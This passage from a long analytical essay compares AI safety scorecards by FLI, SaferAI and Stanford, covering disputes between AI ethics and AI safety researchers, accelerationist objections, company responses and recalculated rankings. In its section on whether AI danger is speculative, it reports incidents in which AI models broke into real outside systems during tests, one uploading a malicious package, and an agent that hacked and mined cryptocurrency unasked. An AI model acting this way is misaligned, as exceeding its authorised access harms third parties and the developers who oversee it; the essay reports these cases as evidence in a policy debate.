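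Yudkowsky gave Albergotti the opposite account. He suspects that AI bias researchers broaden every term for work on preventing extinction to stop that work, and he would like separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, also favored precision: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Later that year, FLI published an index that put deepfakes and extinction under one heading. Its domain grades come closer to the precision Aguirre wanted than its overall grade does.

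### Harms that belong to both camps

Some harms are hard to classify as either present harms or catastrophic risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors list the concentration of power among the dangers that already exist, and FLI mentions it on its page on present harms. Concentrated power is also a catastrophic risk if a small group could use AI to take permanent control of a country. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the pause letter cited, argues that today's AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and told Reuters that AI needn't reach human-level intelligence to do so.

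The remedies overlap as well. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps worry about competitive pressure, want stronger regulation, and think technology companies usually don't take responsibility seriously. Roytburg and Miller pair the ethics side's interest in transparency with the safety side's interest in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Whistleblower protection would help an employee report either wage theft or a reckless experiment, so a rater from either camp could use it as an indicator.

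Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further and put all these harms under one concept of safety. That answers the complaint that safety research leaves out discrimination, but not AlgorithmWatch's main worry. Loi and colleagues accept that research on near harms and research on distant harms could in principle inform each other. They think this fails when one side's method makes extinction outweigh everything else. A scorecard that listed both kinds of harm but weighted them by that method would still have this problem.

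### Who could design a scorecard for both?

If AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together, a rater may have trouble finding people who understand both fields. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two groups are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then classified each paper and author by keywords. Authors whose papers matched only safety terms counted as safety researchers, those whose papers matched only ethics terms counted as ethics researchers, and the rest counted as mixed.

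Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the divide counts against each camp separately but only once in the total. The three numbers are exactly consistent if every author belongs to one of two camps. They must therefore have left the mixed authors out of these figures or assigned them to a side, although 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed. With two camps of these sizes, random pairing would put about half of all collaborations within a camp, so 83.1% still indicates a large divide.

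Another of Roytburg and Miller's findings is less impressive than it sounds. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections between the camps to 5% of papers. In the detailed results, the figure is for authors: the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network, however its members are labelled.

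Safety and ethics researchers are also less far apart than the word "schism" suggests. Of pairs with one researcher from each group, 16.9% were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

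Given the 83.1% figure, a rater that recruits through colleagues will probably end up with a team from one camp. Suitable people are not necessarily scarce, since more than 2,300 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. That count overstates the overlap, because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. The safety list also includes "jailbreaking" and "human feedback", so many of the safety researchers may have no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

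The study also misses many of the people who make scorecards, because it covers conference papers. Many researchers who worry about existential risk have formed their own intellectual community outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch aren't university projects either. The gap between their staff and AI ethics researchers could be wider or narrower than the one at conferences.

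A panel can cover both camps without members who have written papers together. FLI's reviewers grade only the domains in their own fields, so FLI can recruit privacy experts from one camp and experts on loss of control from the other. But then no reviewer has to decide how much a privacy violation matters compared with a missing plan for controlling a powerful system. FLI decides that by weighting the domains equally, and people who have worked on both kinds of harm would be the most useful critics of those weights.

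## The objections from accelerationists and from rated companies

While AI ethics researchers want present harms to count for more, accelerationists doubt that anyone should give AI companies higher ratings for caution at all. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of this case in a 2023 manifesto and in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published the same year on the firm's website, a16z. David Sacks, another investor, brought similar views into government as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post he had left by August 2026.

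Neither of Andreessen's texts mentions safety scorecards, and he wrote both before FLI and SaferAI released their first ratings. Sacks's best-known attacks are on forecasts, state laws and Anthropic. Both men's arguments, like those of the ethics researchers, need adapting before they apply to a rating.

### What caution costs

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good depends on economic growth, which comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he thinks only technology can sustain growth. He considers AI the most important technology because he expects it to help with almost any problem, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls it a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved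 them doesn't exist.

He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. If that holds for AI, a company that delays a useful model loses little compared with everyone else. FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch don't count the loss to everyone else. FLI gives its reviewers evidence on deaths linked to chatbots, but no indicator covers patients whom an earlier model might have saved.

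That is a real gap, but how much it matters depends on the size of the danger. Suppose a year's delay causes a million deaths. Eight billion people are alive now, so the delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at several percent might accept the delay, while someone who puts it near zero would refuse. An accelerationist therefore also has to show that the danger is tiny or that delay wouldn't reduce it.

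Sacks has argued that restraint could backfire. According to Bove (2026), he equated calls for stronger safety measures with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance. FLI's grades lend this some support, because the three Chinese companies it rated got a D- or an F. If only the companies with the best grades slowed down, the lead might pass to companies that FLI considers less safe.

Much of what raters ask for wouldn't slow companies down, though. Publishing a whistleblowing policy, for example, doesn't postpone medical discoveries. Other requests do demand restraint. SaferAI wants companies to stop when their safeguards fall short, and the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse its move away from pausing.

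SaferAI took its methods partly from nuclear power, Andreessen's main example of what caution destroys. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of nuclear plants that would have supplied clean energy. The principle is roughly that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. But aviation, SaferAI's other model, grew into a huge industry despite strict safety rules. Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a DMV for AI, a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) responded in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

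### Is the danger speculative?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no goals of its own, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He asks people who fear it what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was close. Sacks appealed to experience instead, declaring in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because AI had not spiralled out of control and the market was more competitive than many people had expected (Fortune, 2025).

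The demand for a test is hard for raters to meet. If FLI's reviewers wrongly failed a company on existential safety, it is unclear what observation would reveal the mistake.

The comparison with a toaster has become less convincing, however. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

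Meta and Google had the same problem. Meta confirmed a break-in that CNN covered in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems, and The Indian Express reported three such companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These incidents meet part of Andreessen's challenge. One can hypothesize, for example, that a capable model will stop attacking once it encounters signs that the target is real, and in these cases the models didn't stop. They also show that a system's owner doesn't always control it.

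These incidents don't show that AI could end humanity. An accelerationist could call them ordinary accidents with unusually capable software, since people had set the models hacking tasks and a human error gave them the connection. That description fits Alibaba's ROME agent less well, because nobody had asked it to hack or mine cryptocurrency. But even ROME was far from being a system that people couldn't switch off.

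The Trump administration has also treated some dangers from AI as real. After Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended, similar restrictions applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the stated reason for the suspension was national security, which concerns attackers using AI at least as much as AI escaping human control.

It is also unclear whether the grades track this kind of danger. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Anthropic's disclosures, so its July grades don't reflect them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta came first, third and fourth of the nine companies. Companies with better grades may run more tests and admit more of what goes wrong. If so, marking them down for these incidents would give other companies a reason not to disclose their own.

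### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

Leaders of the top-rated companies say the danger is real. In the statement that Cumming quoted, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, said that companies admit the yearly risk of losing control could be one in ten, or even one in three. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that all of this support depends on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the three companies has defined what would start or end a pause.

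On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, revise them over time, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, so the two companies don't yet agree on how to measure ability.

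Accelerationists can explain such warnings without accepting that they are true. Andreessen borrows his explanation from economists who study Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal alcohol. He thinks the same thing happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when a law meant to restrain the biggest banks left them bigger. In AI, he counts some paid safety researchers and ethicists among the bootleggers, and he says we should watch what people do if they warn about AI while building it.

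In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it was trying to get rules that would favour it over competitors (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

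Scorecards could contribute to regulatory capture. Anthropic comes first in the ratings by FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch. If a government copied the raters' criteria into law, the largest companies would find them easiest to meet, because a small startup can't easily afford outside audits or controlled experiments on dangerous uses. This is a good reason to be careful about such a law, but small companies don't always do badly in ratings. Writer and AI21 Labs, both far smaller than Google, came second and third in Stanford's index.

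The argument about motives also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies that regulation might slow. He concedes that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

The limits on ability in the OpenAI proposal would bind the leading companies first, so they would be a strange way to hold back rivals, unless only the leaders could afford the safeguards needed to pass each limit.

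### Points for agreeing with the rater

Accelerationists have a stronger case against the parts of a scorecard that reward opinions. FLI has three such indicators, all under information sharing: whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, how the company engages with proposed safety regulation, and whether it has endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

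*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that FLI itself recruited signatories for that statement, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Kulp that he wanted something like an "FDA for AI", which would require companies to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. In February 2026 FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation across the United States. A company can therefore earn credit in FLI's index for supporting a political demand that FLI is campaigning for.

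A company whose leaders rejected all this could test its models thoroughly and still lose points for their views, though not many. If reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, falling from an A+ to an F on the three that concern these views would lower a company's overall score by about 0.2 points out of 4.3. Full marks on those three could not have lifted Mistral out of the F range. Agreement doesn't seem to raise grades much either. Z.ai's chief executive signed the superintelligence statement, as Cumming noted, but in July 2026 the company got a D for information sharing and a D- overall.

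The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could defend these indicators by saying that a company that denies a danger is unlikely to prepare for it. That is sensible if the danger is real, but accelerationists dispute that it is. For example, FLI criticises Mistral because its leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk, and an accelerationist would say that FLI is penalising the company for disagreeing.

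A scorecard designed by accelerationists would be political too. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but his manifesto praises free markets and lists socialism and central planning among its enemies. Meyer (2023) objected to this claim at the time in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. A rater who graded companies on how quickly they released useful models would build Andreessen's view of markets and progress into the grade.

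### "Ideological" can mean either half of safety

Andreessen's manifesto describes a sixty-year campaign against technology under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His objection applies to the catastrophic conception of safety, much of the work on present harms, and the engineering methods that SaferAI uses.

In his essay for a16z, he treats worries about hate speech, misinformation and biased algorithms as a second kind of doom. He says that a small coastal elite is trying to impose its morality on everyone else, and that activists and governments will use any restriction on AI's output as a first step towards wider censorship. But he accepts some restrictions, such as those on child pornography and incitement to violence. He therefore disagrees with raters of present harms partly over where to draw the line, which is also what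 people dispute about the ADL's definition of antisemitism.

Governments have been more selective. In 2025 British and American officials moved away from fairness and bias while keeping much of the work on weapons and hacking:

| Date | Change | Dropped or criticised | Kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute | Bias and freedom of speech | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
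| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "Censorship and regulations", in the commerce secretary's words | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; opposition to burdensome foreign rules |
| July 2025 | President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" | Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in models that agencies buy | Truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" |

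When Britain set up its institute in 2023, the government said it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of control over AI. When the institute was renamed, its focus narrowed to security and it gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Britain dropped some of the present harms that are most disputed politically, but it still covered others, so the change was not simply a shift from present harms to future catastrophes.

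The American order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls DEI a destructive ideology that can distort a model's output. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for the removal of its system. The order covers only government purchases, so a company can still sell a model that doesn't meet these terms to other customers.

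One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, when people asked for pictures of them. The pictures were inaccurate, though someone might defend them as fair representation. Many fairness tests don't involve this conflict between fairness and accuracy. BBQ, the discrimination test in FLI's evidence, includes questions that don't give enough information to answer, and a model loses points if it fills the gap with a stereotype. A model that truthfully answers that it can't tell does well.

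The order relies on some of the same evidence as the scorecards. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) or the specification for its behaviour. FLI has an indicator for each.

Anthropic has faced both versions of the charge. In October 2025, Sacks was accusing the company of frightening people about catastrophe while it was promising the administration that its AI was not "woke", according to 404 Media. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and major Democratic donor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and appeared to criticise Elon Musk's xAI. Any rating that puts Anthropic near the top and xAI near the bottom, as FLI's does, now becomes part of a partisan quarrel, whether or not the rater wants it to.

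### How companies answered their grades

Most rated companies haven't publicly accused FLI of ideology. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not reply when Reuters asked for comment on the December 2025 index. xAI's reply, "Legacy media lies", was apparently automatic, so it isn't evidence of what the company thinks of FLI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied without disputing a particular grade. OpenAI said that it shares its frameworks and evaluations and tests its models "rigorously", and Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models became more capable.

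In July 2025, Google DeepMind said that critical reports published that month did not reflect "all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". News Sniffer's *AI firms 'unprepared' for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* preserves the comments. The complaint is that outsiders grade a company's paperwork and miss what happens inside it. It applies most directly to SaferAI, but also to FLI.

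Ratings that rely on what companies publish may miss good work that a company keeps private, but they may also make a company look better than it is by crediting false or exaggerated claims. The Future of Life Institute can't check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation.

Companies can also correct some of these omissions. Google DeepMind answered FLI's survey for both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, and got a C each time. In July FLI said it was unclear which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. If such a body exists, Google DeepMind could name it without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

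Other internal work is harder to describe safely, such as work involving details of how to misuse a model, so outsiders need access to assess it. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 both companies were calling for external safety checks while developing private oversight systems, which left open who would choose the watchdogs. In October Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A similar arrangement could show raters some of what they now miss, but only at companies that agree to it.

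Mistral made a more substantial objection after finishing last in July 2026. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it said that FLI's approach penalises open-source work such as its own. Customers can download Mistral's models and add the safety controls that suit them. Mistral also argued that it is dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

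Mistral is right that some of FLI's questions, such as the one on fine-tuning, assume a company keeps control of its model after release. FLI itself lists concentration of power among the harms its index misses, so Mistral gets no direct credit for the benefit it claims for openness.

But this explains little of Mistral's F. Fine-tuning is a small part of the grade, and FLI counts open release in a company's favor on privacy. Z.ai, which also releases its leading model openly, scored more than twice as high as Mistral. A company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Stanford CRFM found that the five companies with open models did better on transparency, on average, than the eight with closed ones, though Mistral was near the bottom.

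In September 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that leading AI companies were using the safety debate as cover for "negligence", according to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026). International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes him as criticizing failures in how companies develop and deploy powerful systems. His criticism is closer to the AI ethics researchers' complaint about accountability than to Andreessen's view that the danger is imaginary. It gives him a reason to want outside scrutiny of AI companies, including his own.

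### What does taking part show?

Five of eight companies answered FLI's survey for the December 2025 index, and five of nine did for July 2026. Tegmark told Axios that this participation "shows that they care" and that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He may be right, but companies also have a simpler reason to participate, since answering the survey is one of FLI's indicators.

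That indicator alone is nominally worth at most about 0.07 points, but the answers could be worth more because they give reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. For example, 16 of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing policies, which companies don't always publish.

The five companies that answered the survey in July 2026 took the top five places. They averaged 1.83 points, against 0.58 for the four that didn't, though Z.ai, which answered, beat Alibaba, which didn't, by only 0.01. Meta came sixth in December, when it was the only American company not to answer. It answered the next survey and rose to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

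Answering the survey may raise a company's grade, and companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but neither fully explains the grades. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers had strong reasons to mark xAI down after its image generator produced sexual images of children.

Participation in Stanford's Transparency Index fell much further. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the Stanford team approached (74%) agreed to prepare reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 (30%) did. The percentage fell partly because the team asked more companies, but the number agreeing also halved. All seven had taken part the year before. Among the nine companies the index scored in both years, the number preparing reports fell only from nine to seven, as Anthropic and Mistral stopped.

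| Company | Answered FLI's survey, 2026 | Prepared a Stanford report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Not scored |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | No | No |

Stanford's index has many questions about training data, a sensitive subject during copyright lawsuits, while FLI's survey is shorter and mostly covers safety practices. This may be why Anthropic answered FLI and not Stanford, but a company might also prefer the rater that ranks it first.

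A company's refusal to take part is just as hard to interpret, because the company might object to the rater's politics, have too few staff to answer, fear a lawsuit or have little to report. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI took part in neither FLI's project nor Stanford's. FLI campaigns for AI regulation, while Stanford's index is mainly about disclosure, so companies objecting only to FLI's politics would have had less reason to turn down Stanford.

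## Do the rankings change when the definition of safety changes?

The dispute over definitions matters little to someone who only wants to know which company is safest, unless the definition changes the rankings. Published scores allow a rough test of whether it does. Among the companies FLI rates, the top three stay much the same whether safety means preventing catastrophes or avoiding present harms, but the order below them changes a lot. The top-ranked company changes once the list includes companies that FLI leaves out.

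### Re-averaging FLI's grades

FLI publishes a numeric total for each company but only letter grades for its six domains. Re-averaging the domains therefore requires converting the letters back to numbers on FLI's scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and an F is zero. The resulting averages are too low because FLI seems to round down. A C+ can stand for anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F for anything under 0.7.

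In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55 when converted to numbers, while its published total is 2.66. Z.ai's grades average 0.57, while its published total is 0.88. Alibaba ranks ahead of Z.ai on these averages but behind it on the published totals, so small gaps between converted scores mean little.

The domains closest to the catastrophic conception are risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. Anthropic got a C+, a B- and a D+ in these, which gives (2.3 + 2.7 + 1.3) ÷ 3 = 2.10. A rough stand-in for the engineering conception replaces existential safety with governance, since safety engineers care about who is responsible for a risk. That gives Anthropic (2.3 + 2.7 + 3.0) ÷ 3 = 2.67. The Current Harms grade can represent present harms by itself. This table applies the same arithmetic to all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July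 2026 edition, with each company's place in brackets:

| Company | Published total | Catastrophic | Engineering | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (1) | 2.10 (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.7 (1) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (2) | 1.97 (2) | 2.20 (2) | 2.0 (2=) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (3) | 1.77 (3) | 2.00 (3) | 2.0 (2=) |
| Meta | 1.32 (4) | 1.00 (4) | 1.43 (4) | 0.7 (6=) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (5) | 0.23 (6=) | 0.23 (7) | 1.7 (4=) |
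| Alibaba | 0.87 (6) | 0.23 (6=) | 0.47 (6) | 1.7 (4=) |
| xAI | 0.65 (7) | 0.57 (5) | 0.57 (5) | 0.0 (8=) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (8) | 0.00 (8=) | 0.00 (8=) | 0.7 (6=) |
| Mistral | 0.33 (9) | 0.00 (8=) | 0.00 (8=) | 0.0 (8=) |

Anthropic comes first in every column, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind always come next. When only current harms count, Meta drops from fourth to joint sixth, and xAI drops from fifth on catastrophic risk to joint last, while Z.ai and Alibaba rise. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba has published a safety framework, which lowers their scores on catastrophic risk, but both scored higher than Meta on current harms. Whether Meta or Alibaba ranks higher therefore depends on which definition is used.

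The published totals limit the rounding error enough to establish that Google DeepMind is third and Meta fourth on catastrophic risk. First place is less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for risk assessment, but FLI says OpenAI led that domain, and a big enough lead could put it slightly ahead of Anthropic across the three domains. Z.ai could also be ahead of xAI.

Earlier editions show a similar pattern, except that the definition changed the winner in at least one of them. In December 2025, xAI tied with Meta for fourth on the catastrophic domains (0.77 each) and came last on current harms. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a B for current harms and Anthropic a B-, although Anthropic led overall by 2.64 to 2.10.

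### Comparing FLI with Stanford's index

Re-averaging FLI's scores uses only the judgments of FLI's own reviewers. Stanford's Transparency Index offers a comparison from a different team, which scored companies on disclosure. Seven companies appear in the December 2025 editions of both indexes, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, one takes the difference between each company's two places, squares it and adds up the results. The scores here come from the Future of Life Institute and from Wan and colleagues, and the places count only the seven shared companies:

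| Company | FLI score | FLI place | Stanford score | Stanford place | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 2.08 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 6 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 7 | 26 | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 16. For n companies, the correlation is 1 − (6 × sum) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 96 ÷ 336, or about 0.71. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but those scores would not change the order.

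With just seven companies, a correlation of 0.71 supports only a weak conclusion. If someone shuffled one of the lists at random, the two would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. So there is probably some real agreement, but its strength is very uncertain. In FLI's list, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from last. If FLI's reviewers had scored xAI 0.2 points lower, xAI would have come last in both lists and the correlation would have risen to 0.93.

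Other editions of FLI's index give similar figures, at 0.71 for July 2025 (six shared companies) and 0.79 for July 2026 (eight). But DeepSeek, not xAI, moves most in the 2026 comparison.

Most of the agreement comes from the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rank correlation between the catastrophic and current harms columns of FLI's 2026 grades is 0.74 after an adjustment for ties, but it falls to 0.06 without those three. Removing them from the comparison with Stanford leaves a correlation of −0.4, though the four remaining companies are too few to show much.

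### When the order reverses

The Transparency Index covers many subjects, and its total hides how differently companies do on them. These are the correlations between FLI's December 2025 order and some of the index's parts, for the same seven companies:

| Part of the Transparency Index | Indicators | Correlation with FLI's order |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards built into the model | 5 | 0.80 |
| Risks | 5 | 0.76 |
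| Data acquisition, including labour | 12 | 0.05 |
| Computing power, including energy and water | 9 | −0.77 |
| Properties of the training data | 5 | −0.87 |

FLI and Stanford broadly agree on risks and safeguards, but their orders are nearly opposite on computing power. Stanford gave Anthropic and OpenAI 0% in that category, while DeepSeek, sixth of the seven developers in FLI's order, scored 44% by disclosing details such as its hardware and how long training took.

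The most negative figure depends on a difference of one point. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned one of the five points for data properties, for stating how much data they used, and the other four companies earned none. Those three are also the only companies of the seven that let people download their flagship models, so the reversal may mostly reflect the difference between open and closed developers. Wan and colleagues also note that the companies whose models probably took the most computing power to train disclose the least about it. A very capable model may therefore help a company in FLI's index, by giving it more reason to test for dangers, but also make it more secretive about how it built the model.

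Developers earn these points for disclosure, not for using less energy or treating authors better. The reversal still matters to the dispute over definitions because AI ethics researchers have long complained about secrecy over training data and environmental costs. A rating built only on those subjects would put some of FLI's leaders near the bottom.

### The companies that only one rater includes

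The biggest difference between the two indexes is which companies they cover, and a correlation for shared companies leaves that out. FLI's index includes none of Stanford's top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs).

Nobody knows how FLI's reviewers would have graded the three missing companies. If the three had come first in FLI's index, in the same order as in Stanford's, the rank correlation for all ten companies would have been 0.90, a strong agreement. If they had come last, in that same order, it would have been −0.37, a mild disagreement.

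The choice of companies is part of a rater's conception of safety. FLI's focus on the most capable models suits a concern with catastrophe. A rater worried mainly about children would probably start with the chatbots that children use. That rater might leave out IBM too, but because it sells its models mainly to businesses. The Stanford team wanted companies with prominent models and a mix of business types, kinds of model and regions.

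Companies also influence which developers are rated. Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others, declined to take part in Stanford's 2025 index and received no score. Others that hadn't submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI, received scores because the Stanford team considered them too important to leave out. One company that declined said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for firms that sell to other businesses, although the three top scorers all do so.

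### Scope, measurement and weight

Researchers have studied the same problem in ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six rating agencies and traced their disagreement to three sources. Berg (2022), in *ESG Measurement and Impact*, defines each with a question:

- **Scope:** which attributes does the rating include?
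- **Measurement:** how does the rater measure each attribute?
- **Weight:** how does the rater combine the indicators?

Ratings can differ in scope, such as whether they include privacy, and in how they measure the same topic. For whistleblower protection, Stanford gives a company a point for disclosing a policy, whereas FLI's reviewers also consider how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

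Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings to measurement, meaning that raters assess the same thing differently. They attribute 38% to scope and only 6% to weight. These percentages may not carry over to AI, but they are a reason not to assume that raters disagree mainly because they have different priorities.

Re-averaging FLI's grades isolates scope fairly well, at the level of whole domains. Every domain grade stays the same, so differences in measurement can't explain why Meta and xAI move. But dropping a domain is the same as giving it no weight, so a separate test of weight has to keep all six domains and change only how much each one counts.

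Alibaba would outrank Meta only if current harms counted for much more of the grade. With letter grades converted to numbers, Meta averages 1.12 across the other five domains and Alibaba averages 0.48, a lead of 0.64 for Meta. Alibaba leads by 1.0 on current harms. If current harms count for a share w of the grade and the other domains split the rest equally, the two companies tie when 0.64 × (1 − w) = 1.0 × w, so w is about 39%. FLI would have to more than double the domain's present share of 17% before Alibaba passed Meta. Moderate changes in weight therefore matter less here than leaving subjects out, which is consistent with the small role of weight in ESG ratings. Weights matter more where scores are close, as they are for Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's table.

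FLI and Stanford include different attributes and also measure and combine them differently, so comparing their ratings can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Separating the three effects would require sorting all the indicators into common categories, as Berg and colleagues did for ESG ratings, and then comparing the scores within each category.

Comparing FLI with SaferAI comes closer to testing whether measurement alone changes the ratings, because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators but FLI's own reviewers do the scoring. In the 2025 study behind SaferAI's ratings, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, a difference of one point on a scale that ends at 4.3. Some of the disagreement between the two raters may come from differences in the evidence or its date,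 and Google DeepMind revised its framework during SaferAI's analysis. But even when raters share a definition and a list of criteria, they can disagree about how well a company meets them.

For comparison, MIT Sloan reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the scores of five ESG agencies in an early version of the study. The 0.71 for FLI and Stanford compares the ranks of only seven companies, so it doesn't clearly show more or less agreement. In a later summary of the work, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. AI scorecards have the same problem, because their raters have no equivalent of a loan default that everyone accepts as the test of safety.

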